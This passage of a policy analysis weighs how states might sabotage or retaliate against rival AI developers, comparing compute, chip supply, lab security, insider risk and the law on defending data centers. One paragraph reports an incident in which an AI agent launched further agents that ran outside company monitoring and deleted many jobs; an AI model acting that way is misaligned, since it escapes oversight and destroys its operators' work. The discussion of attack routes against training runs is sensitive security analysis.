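Even if B destroyed a training cluster in reply, it might still be worse off than before A attacked. If B had less computing power than A to begin with and destroys only as much as it lost, it ends up further behind in relative terms. B also can't destroy a method that A's researchers have published, or a model that A has copied elsewhere. Governments can hurt a rival's companies without sabotage, and China has done so to American chip firms in several ways, but these methods work slowly.

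### The targets compared

The recovery times in this table are rough, because few of these attacks have ever happened.

| Target | What the victim loses | Time to recover | Visibility | Risk to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The current training run, and the chips too if the attack is physical | Weeks or months for a spoiled run, up to about two years for a destroyed site | Low for corrupted calculations, high for an explosion | Low for corrupted calculations; workers are at risk in a physical attack |
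| Power supply | The use of chips that still work | Hours to many months, depending on what needs replacing | High | High if homes and hospitals share the supply |
| Chip supply | Future growth; installed chips keep running | Years for an advanced factory | High | High in a physical attack, probably in a third country |
| Stored models and data | Finished work | Hours with a good backup, otherwise as long as it takes to redo the work | Often low | Low |
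| Staff | Skills and unwritten knowledge | Months or years for leading researchers | Varies | None for a visa ban, extreme for violence |
| Company sites abroad | Regional services, and increasingly training capacity | More than nine months so far for Amazon's Gulf sites | High | Falls mostly on people in the host country |

Striking the cluster where A trains its best model would harm A's project most directly. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing from satellite images, permits and sales records. Rebuilding on an existing site might be quicker if the grid connection survived.

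In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure far from population centers. This would save lives in an attack, but it might also make an attack more likely, because a government could order one without expecting to kill many civilians.

Cutting the power stops a cluster without ruining its chips, so the harm is easier to reverse. A power cut would probably hurt the United States more than China. Chinese AI companies are short of chips but have plenty of electricity, TIME reports, while energy is the input for which the United States is least competitive. For the same reason, losing chips would hurt China more.

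Attacking chip production would be a poor way to make up for a three-month delay. Almost all the computing behind notable AI models depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Destroying its factories would harm a third country without affecting the chips A has already installed. If China carried out the attack, it could also harm itself, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

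Actions against staff range most widely in severity. B could refuse visas to A's researchers, freeze their assets or arrest them when they travel. Killing them would be far graver than damaging any machine, and their colleagues would still know most of what they knew.

Sites abroad are becoming more valuable targets. Most of the Amazon data centers that Iran struck did ordinary cloud work, but Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, when its first part opens around December 2026. Epoch projects that the site will reach the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028, nearly twice what the largest American site has now.

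### How much computing is in one place

According to Epoch AI's figures from October 2026, 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Companies in both countries also use data centers elsewhere, so these shares, which count chips by location, don't measure who benefits from them.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. About one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order is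 uncertain. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Chinese sites are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent as many as Colossus 2. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 in January 2026.

Even so, no single site holds much of a country's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the sites it tracked in March 2026, or 26 percent of the world's AI computing. An earlier count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put about 15 percent of the world total at 13 large American sites. Given the American share of that total, destroying all 13 would have eliminated only about a fifth of American AI computing.

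That might still be a disaster for one developer, because its best training run may depend on one or two of those sites. The developer would recover sooner if it could get computing from someone else. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the top laboratories, so a government or a cloud company could reassign some of it after an attack. This would be easier in the United States, where Epoch estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Less computing may be available to reassign in the future, though, because Epoch expects that the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

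### Equal damage and a restored balance

Equal retaliation may not be enough to restore the balance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that state A has 100 units of computing and state B has 60, so A has 1.67 times as much. A then destroys 20 of B's units. If B destroys 20 of A's units in return, A has 80 and B has 40, so A now has twice as much.

| Situation | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Difference |
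|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 |
| After A's attack | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 60 |
| B destroys 20 units in reply | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | 40 |
| B destroys about 33 units in reply | 67 | 40 | 1.67 | 27 |

If B destroys as many units as it lost, the difference returns to 40 units, but the ratio of A's computing to B's is still 2.0. To restore the original ratio, B has to destroy the same share of A's computing as it lost of its own, which is a third of A's 100 units, or about 33.

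The ratio is probably the better measure of who is ahead, because developers tend to get noticeably better models by multiplying their computing power, so a fixed number of extra chips matters less as the totals grow. But if B destroyed 33 units in response to losing 20, A might well call it escalation, while B would say it had only restored the balance. Neither calculation settles whether the response would be proportionate under the law, which has its own test.

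The gap between the two goals is much wider for the United States and China, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power. If an American attack destroyed Horinger, China would have to destroy around 580,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, about half of Colossus 2, to restore the ratio. If China destroyed all of Colossus 2, the United States could restore the ratio by destroying about 160,000 H100-equivalents in China, roughly twice what Horinger has. The side with less computing power has to destroy more than it lost, and it may have fewer means of doing so.

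These calculations treat every chip as equally important, which is their main weakness. For example, B might lose 20 units that were training its best model and, in retaliation, destroy 33 that A was using to recommend videos.

### How fast each side can rebuild

Now suppose B has made the equal reply, so A has 80 units and B has 40, and that neither side would have grown otherwise. A can buy advanced chips freely and replaces its 20 lost units in six months. B is cut off from those chips and needs two years to replace its own 20. After six months A is back at 100 units while B has only 45, so the ratio has risen from 2.0 to 2.22.

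If B can buy chips freely and A is the one cut off, the same reply more than restores the balance. After six months B has 60 units again and A has 85, a ratio of 1.42, which leaves B in a better position than before A attacked. How many units B should destroy therefore depends on supply chains at least as much as on the damage it suffered.

China is the side that is cut off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. At those rates, Nvidia would take about two and a half weeks to make enough chips to replace Colossus 2, and Huawei would take 15 months. Horinger is smaller, and Huawei could replace it in about five weeks if it gave those chips to nobody else.

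Huawei's output could fall further behind Nvidia's. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and Epoch expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled chips make up part of the shortfall. Epoch's central estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. A war or a serious crisis would probably make smuggling harder.

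Producing chips is only part of rebuilding. Nvidia's customers are already waiting for its output, so another customer would have to give up its place in the queue. The chips also need a building with power and cooling, and at Horinger each building has taken about two years on average from the start of work on its shell to full operation.

Growth makes these losses matter less for a side that keeps its suppliers. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If B's total had been growing at that rate and its orders still arrived after the attack, it would be back at 60 units in less than four months. A year after the attack, it would have 13 percent less computing power than without the attack. B might reasonably decide not to go to war over such a loss.

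### What destroying hardware cannot undo

Computing is only one source of A's lead, and B's retaliation can't remove the others. If A's researchers have found a better way to train models, they will still know it and can use it on the chips that survive. If they have published it, anyone else can use it too. A more efficient method also reduces the number of chips A needs, so A may partly recover before it replaces any of the chips it lost.

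Retaliation can also come too late to stop A from using a new model. Suppose A finished training its best model during the three months B spent looking for the fault. B can destroy the cluster where A trained it, but A can still run the model if it has one surviving copy of the weights and some other chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, unless A wants to run a great many copies.

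B could not take open models away from their users, who already have copies. An attack on Alibaba's or DeepSeek's data centers would delay the next model but would have very little effect on users of the current ones.

Destroying hardware can still reduce how many experiments A's researchers run and how many copies of a model work at once. Those losses would matter most if A depended on large numbers of AI systems to do its research, and much less if A already had the advantage B feared.

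### Pressure on companies without sabotage

A government can also harm a rival's companies by investigating them, closing its market to them or refusing them materials. China has done all three to American firms, either in response to US export controls and tariffs or during trade disputes. None of these measures is known to have been a reply to sabotage.

In May 2023 China's internet regulator ruled that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The decision closed off some sales but didn't cripple the company. Micron posted record revenue in June 2026, although its Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC were gaining market share (Liu, 2026, *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge*). In November Micron still had a large business linked to China, which management expected to matter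 less over time (Duprey, 2026, *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue*).

The case against Nvidia has lasted longer. China opened an antitrust investigation in December 2024 and nine months later made a preliminary finding that the company had broken competition law and the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking firm. The regulator had not published a final ruling by December 3, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). The conditions require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. Nvidia replies that the findings concern its compliance with US export controls, which force it to sell weaker chips in China. If so, the company can't satisfy both governments, and China can maintain the threat of a penalty for as long as it is useful.

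A country uses entity lists to name foreign companies and restrict dealings with them. China's "unreliable entity list" lets it bar a company from trade and investment, and a separate list stops Chinese exporters from sending certain goods to the companies on it. China suspended many of its 2025 listings for a year under a trade truce with the United States. On November 9, 2026, it extended a broad suspension of countermeasures that probably covers those listings.

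The extension also covers rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it. It has suspended its sweeping October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But its April 2025 licensing rules for seven other elements remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has separately suspended some restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

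A sabotaged state has reason to prefer such measures because they kill nobody and are much less likely to start a war than a strike on a data center. B can also impose them without publishing its evidence against A or using up secret access to A's networks. B can tighten or relax them in small steps, which it cannot do with the damage from an explosion. China, for example, extended its suspension for only two months while it negotiated.

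But these measures are a poor way to restore the balance within months. A ban on Micron's products doesn't interrupt a training run, and a shortage of magnets would take time to affect data centers, if it did at all. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so China has to pressure their suppliers instead. A's government might also not recognize the measures as a reply to sabotage, because China uses the same ones in ordinary trade disputes. The state that imposes them also loses some of its own supplies and customers.

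The United States can affect the balance through economic pressure, because it can decide how many advanced chips China may buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so refusing a sale of that size would deny China roughly 37 times the computing at Horinger. But the United States can only threaten to withhold chips it would otherwise have sold, so the stricter its existing controls, the weaker the threat.

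## Are privately owned Western AI companies softer targets than China's?

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, like their Western counterparts, although the Chinese state has more control over them. The common claim that Western companies would be softer targets because they are private therefore rests on a mistaken premise. Whether they are softer depends on what the attacker wants to do. Western companies are probably easier to infiltrate with human agents, and they have more facilities within reach of Iranian drones and more shareholders whom an attack could frighten. Chinese companies, however, would take far longer to replace lost chips. It is unclear which side is more exposed to hackers, because there is good evidence that American laboratories can't keep out a determined state but almost no public evidence about Chinese ones.

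### Who owns and controls the developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu are not state-owned enterprises in the way that China's big telecom operators are. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Huawei says its employees own it through a body attached to its trade union. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, took money from several local governments' investment funds before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

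Beijing has influence over these companies without owning them. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party branches. Government-linked funds also hold "golden shares", stakes of about one percent that can come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work.

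In the United States, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors are allowed to weigh the public interest against profit. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion in March. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US export control directive as a direct demonstration of the control that the government can exert over any AI laboratory.

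Chinese companies have stricter security duties on paper. China's cybersecurity law makes network operators meet requirements that rise with the harm a breach would cause, but there is little public information about how well AI developers comply. In the United States, California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights but sets no minimum standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the federal government would compel companies to do more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

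State ownership wouldn't guarantee better security. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching networks at several US government agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and the FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). If that is right, a laboratory run by the US government might be no harder to break into than a private one.

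### Seven meanings of "soft"

A company can be a soft target in some respects and a hard one in others, so a single ranking of the two countries would obscure important differences. The table answers seven questions separately.

| Question | Softer side | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state's hackers get in? | Unclear | Good on American laboratories, very thin on Chinese ones |
| Can an attacker recruit insiders? | Western, probably | Moderate |
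| Can an attacker find the right building? | Western, but much less so for an attacker with spy satellites | Good |
| Can an attacker physically reach it? | Western in the Gulf; at home it depends on the method | Good on the Gulf, thin elsewhere |
| How long would recovery take? | Chinese | Good on chips, thin on everything else |
| Would an attack hurt share prices? | Western | Moderate |
| What price would the attacker expect to pay? | Unclear | Thin |

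### Breaking in

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) provides the usual scale for the security of AI laboratories. It defines five levels by the kind of attacker that a laboratory could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort, and Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. A laboratory at Level 4 could stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major powers. At Level 5, it could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) credits those top institutions with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art."

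No American laboratory is publicly known to have reached Level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading developers at roughly Level 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

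Anthropic's description of its own defenses weakens that objection. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, the company's protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who use new combinations of zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Its policy does cover state-sponsored programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques," according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but a state that wanted to spoil a particular training run would be targeting the company specifically.

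RAND's levels were designed around theft, so a laboratory's level may overstate how well it could resist sabotage. A thief has to move a very large file out of the network without anyone noticing, so Anthropic limits how much data can leave. That limit does little to stop a saboteur, who only has to get in and change something. Some of the company's other controls, such as letting only approved programs run on its machines, would help against both.

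An accident at Anthropic suggests how damage to a cluster could escape notice. According to the same blogger, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. Still, if a saboteur had made small changes to calculations on the same cluster, no jobs would have disappeared to alert the company.

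The publicly known intrusions at American laboratories did much less harm than a state could do. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In 2026 a few contractors who labeled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. They didn't reach the model's weights, and nothing suggests that they could have interfered with a training run. But they were not intelligence officers, and Anthropic learned of the access only from an outside tip, after which it shut the access off within 90 minutes.

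In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to close some of these gaps after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes improved security, but most of them came before the August report that excludes sophisticated state attackers.

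The best counterargument is that much of the developers' computing sits in data centers run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have fought state hackers for many years and have far larger security teams than a laboratory could hire. But in 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the emails of senior US officials, and a government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. Using several providers also creates more places to attack. Anthropic warns that it is adding computing at providers whose security is not equally mature.

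Nobody is known to have published a comparable assessment of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Huawei. Two incidents suggest that China's technology companies are not especially hard to break into. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that exposed chat histories and secret keys to anyone on the internet. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network years earlier and copied its source code. Neither case shows how well a Chinese training cluster is protected today, because the Huawei operation is old and the DeepSeek exposure involved a badly configured database rather than a cluster.

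Chinese developers that plan to publish their models' weights have less reason to invest in some kinds of security, because they lose little if someone steals the weights a month early. They still need to protect their training runs, but they may not have built the controls that more secretive companies use to guard weights. Some of those controls would also hinder a saboteur.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China. His concern is reasonable, since better hacking tools help whichever side is attacking, including weaker attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026)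 describes attackers ranging from state services to individuals and predicts that more of them will adopt AI tools that automate the steps of an attack. Even a year-old estimate of either country's defenses may therefore be too optimistic.

### Recruiting insiders

An insider can avoid many of the obstacles that hackers face. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on how AI companies could protect their research methods, identifies 44 ways an adversary might obtain them. The experts consulted for the report rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability to exploit. The report is about stealing ideas, but an engineer who can be persuaded to copy a secret might also agree to alter a line of code.

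American laboratories are exposed to insider threats partly because of how they became successful. They hire from all over the world, their researchers talk at conferences and change employers often, and some researchers have relatives whom foreign governments could threaten. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Until May 2025, Anthropic's main security standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The company then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

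The group of outside contractors is much larger. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Such contractors rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings in training. A hostile contractor could submit misleading ratings, but one person's work would be a very small part of the total, so corrupting a training run this way would take many recruits or poor checks on the data.

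American companies have started to take spying more seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that their top two levels of protection would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and that some of this might be impossible without government help. A laboratory that adopted all these measures would lose some of the people it most wants to hire.

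Chinese companies may already accept more restrictions. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports, and other reports said that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Foreign agencies have also struggled to protect their agents in China. According to the New York Times, the government killed or imprisoned at least a dozen CIA sources between about 2010 and 2012. But many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked in the West, so American intelligence has probably had chances to approach them there. Restrictions can also create resentment that recruiters can exploit. Western laboratories still look easier to recruit spies in, but successful spies stay hidden, so the known cases are a poor guide to how many there are on either side.

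### Finding the building

American companies announce their largest data centers, apply for building permits and argue with local residents about water and electricity. Researchers can then check the size of a site from satellite images. Anyone can look up the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, online. China publishes less, so outside estimates of its computing capacity are less certain.

But an attacker can't tell from a building's location what is running inside it. RUSI points out that hyperscale providers do not publish who their clients are or where they host each client's work, and that they can move work between regions. An attacker who wanted to hit a particular customer of Amazon's cloud would have trouble choosing a building. Hiding a frontier training run is harder, because few sites are large enough for one.

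The difference in openness matters most for an attacker with weak intelligence services. American spy satellites can detect a very large Chinese data center by its heat and power lines, and Chinese satellites can do the same in the United States, so neither government needs building permits to find such sites. A country such as Iran would benefit far more from the information that American companies publish.

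Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. If the United States underestimates a hidden Chinese project, it may wrongly think that an attack would settle the race. If it overestimates the project, it may attack one that was never close to catching up. Chinese secrecy could therefore discourage a cautious attacker but provoke a frightened one, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### Reaching the building

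The case that Western companies are softer targets is strongest in the Gulf. Iran hit Amazon's data centers there with cheap drones, and OpenAI's partners are building a far larger site in Abu Dhabi. RUSI describes the presence of Alibaba and other Chinese companies in the region as smaller, though growing, so they have less to lose there.

China has some exposure abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. Local companies often own such sites and rent the computing to Chinese customers. An attack on one would then destroy a local company's property, and the Chinese customer would lose time but few chips of its own. These sites are therefore bad targets for a state that wants to punish China and keep good relations with Southeast Asian countries.

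For data centers on each country's own territory, the answer depends on how the attacker strikes. The United States has bases in Japan and Guam, as well as bombers and submarines that can launch missiles at Chinese territory. China's conventional forces would have much more trouble reaching data centers in Texas or Indiana. In a war, Chinese data centers would therefore probably be more exposed to missile attack than American ones, although some of China's largest are far inland and attacking them would risk nuclear war.

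In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia, launched them from trucks and damaged bombers at bases thousands of miles from the front. A small team planning a similar attack on a data center would probably find it easier to rent a truck and a warehouse in the United States than in China, where the police watch foreigners more closely. This judgment is based on how open the two societies are, since no such attempt against an AI data center is publicly known in either country.

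### Recovering from an attack

China is weakest here, because Huawei makes AI chips far more slowly than Nvidia does. Cloud companies can also move ordinary work to other regions, as Amazon did after the Iranian strikes, and American companies have many more regions to choose from than Chinese ones. Moving work helps less when a training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place.

China's dependence on foreign hardware gives an attacker another route for sabotage. A large part of China's computing runs on Nvidia chips, many of them smuggled. Smuggled chips pass through several middlemen, and their buyers can't easily ask Nvidia to check them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" (hidden ways to track or disable a chip) in its H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator published no evidence, so the episode shows only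 that Chinese officials fear tampering.

American companies also depend on foreign suppliers, because most of their advanced chips come from Taiwan. In peacetime this doesn't weaken them much, since the factories are running and serve American customers first. In a war over Taiwan, the United States and China could both lose their best source of chips at once. China would then have an advantage because it already makes some of its own, although slowly.

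China would have other advantages in rebuilding. It has spare electricity, and if the government ordered it, state-owned grid companies and telecom operators could quickly connect a replacement site or hand over computing capacity. We can only guess how quickly, because China has not publicly had to do it. China might even recover sooner than the United States from an attack that destroyed a power supply but left the chips intact. If the chips were destroyed, Chinese companies would be much worse off.

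### Frightening investors

An attack on an American AI company could do damage well beyond the company, because a handful of technology companies make up a large share of the US stock market's value. RUSI listed this among Iran's possible reasons for hitting Amazon. Commercial news alone can cause large losses. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

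China is less exposed to this kind of pressure. Huawei is not publicly traded, and neither was DeepSeek when its model caused the fall in Nvidia's share price. Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded, and foreign investors own many of their shares, but Chinese state funds have often bought shares to stop a fall in the mainland market. Chinese leaders also don't face voters whose retirement savings shrink when share prices fall.

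A fall in share prices doesn't destroy chips or interrupt a training run, though, and it slows a rival's AI project only if it lasts long enough to make investors stop funding new data centers. Nvidia's share price recovered, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. A large attack on American companies would also hurt Chinese exporters and foreign holders of American shares, so some of the harm would fall on China itself. Iran has less reason to hold back, because sanctions have largely cut it off from Western finance.

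### The price an attacker expects to pay

Private ownership might matter most in how a government responds to an attack. In 2014 President Obama called the destruction of computers at Sony "cyber vandalism" and eventually responded with sanctions. A president would be very unlikely to describe an attack on a nuclear weapons laboratory that way. A state that expects such a mild response may consider a private company a low-risk target even if its security is excellent.

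Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This threat is a good reason not to bomb a campus in Indiana or black out the city next to it, but it is hardly credible as a response to training-run errors that took engineers three months to find. Attackers may also have spared the grid for other reasons, since no country able to take it down has been at war with the United States.

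Nuclear weapons protect Chinese companies as well. China's pledge never to use them first makes its nuclear threat against a conventional strike less explicit than the American one, but no American president could be sure that China would keep the pledge while missiles were landing in Inner Mongolia. Openly attacking the other's homeland would therefore be very risky for either country.

There is little evidence for comparing how China and the United States respond to covert sabotage. China has accused the NSA of hacking a university and the center that keeps China's official time, and in 2025 it put three people it described as NSA agents on a wanted list. These responses were about as mild as American ones. But no publicly known attack has destroyed the computers of a leading Chinese technology company, so the Sony case has no Chinese counterpart. Beijing might treat an attack on DeepSeek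 as the company's own problem or, given how closely it has tied AI to national strength, as an attack on the state regardless of who owns the company.

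## Who defends a private AI company, and who pays when it is hit?

A private AI company has to guard its own networks and buildings, but it depends on governments to intercept a missile or retaliate against the state that launched it. American law forbids the company to hack its attacker in return. Classifying data centers as critical infrastructure doesn't oblige a government to defend any particular one. If an attack succeeds, the company and its customers will probably bear much of the loss, because many insurance policies don't cover war damage, and investment treaties offer little help.

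### What companies and governments each control

The company decides who enters its buildings, what software runs on its clusters and where it keeps its backups. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon could repair its equipment and move customers to other regions, but it relied on the host governments and their allies to stop the drones. A data-center owner in the United States couldn't simply install its own air defenses either, because federal law treats drones as aircraft. Shooting one down can be a crime, and so can jamming its radio signals.

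Governments also have intelligence that companies lack, but it doesn't always lead to a useful warning. The NSA had reportedly been inside North Korean networks before the attack on Sony, yet the attack succeeded. An agency may miss the significance of what it sees, or keep quiet to protect its source.

The US agency that most directly helps companies defend themselves is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's workforce by about a third, while obtaining $1 billion for offensive cyber operations.

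### Do data centers count as critical infrastructure?

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and neither data centers nor AI is one of them. Many data centers are covered indirectly, as part of the information technology and communications sectors, so accounts differ on whether they already count as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that because data centers lack their own designation, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. An industry representative told a House hearing in April that data centers were already part of the government's discussions about critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

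In the United States, designation as critical infrastructure mainly gives companies access to help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an incident, often free. The article describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation for an AI sector, led by CISA, that would include model weights and chips as well as data centers. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads the sector. CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under a program that began in July 2026. A bill in Congress, the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, would have CISA identify which data centers to treat as critical.

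The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that didn't create legal duties for their owners. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create such duties by making data centers an essential service under existing security regulations, according to the UK Government. It would cover shared data centers above one megawatt and set a higher threshold for those that a company runs only for itself, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The main duties will need further regulations before they apply.

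The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 already lists data center and cloud providers among its sectors of high criticality. These providers must manage security risks, send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours of learning of it. The directive doesn't treat a company's in-house data center as a data center service, so a laboratory that trains models only in its own data centers might fall outside that category.

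The British and European duties fall mostly on operators. They may make a covert intrusion easier to detect, but they don't require a government to station air defenses near a data center, retaliate for an attack or pay for the damage.

### Why a company may not strike back

If the company in state B is American and finds the code spoiling its training run, it may remove the code, block the servers that sent it and plant decoys on its own network. But it may not break into those servers, even to delete files the intruders stole. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, prohibits unauthorized access to other people's computers and has no exception for victims acting in self-defense. Breaking in could lead to prosecution and a lawsuit from the server's owner, who may be another victim whose server the intruders had taken over.

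The act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational*, no court has decided whether that exemption also protects a company working on an agency's behalf.

People who want to loosen the ban argue that companies own most of the networks under attack and employ many of the best hackers, while the government is too slow or too busy to respond to most intrusions. Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, says Russia and China already use private hackers at scale. Opponents worry that a company will identify the wrong attacker or hit a foreign government by accident. *Delegating Hacking Back*, a law review article about ransomware, takes a middle position and proposes that the government license selected contractors to hack back.

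The case against letting companies retaliate is stronger when the saboteur is a state. Even the FBI had trouble persuading experts that North Korea had attacked Sony, and a company would usually have less evidence. The company would also choose its response without knowing what its government was planning, and might expose access to the attacker's networks that an intelligence agency was saving for its own retaliation.

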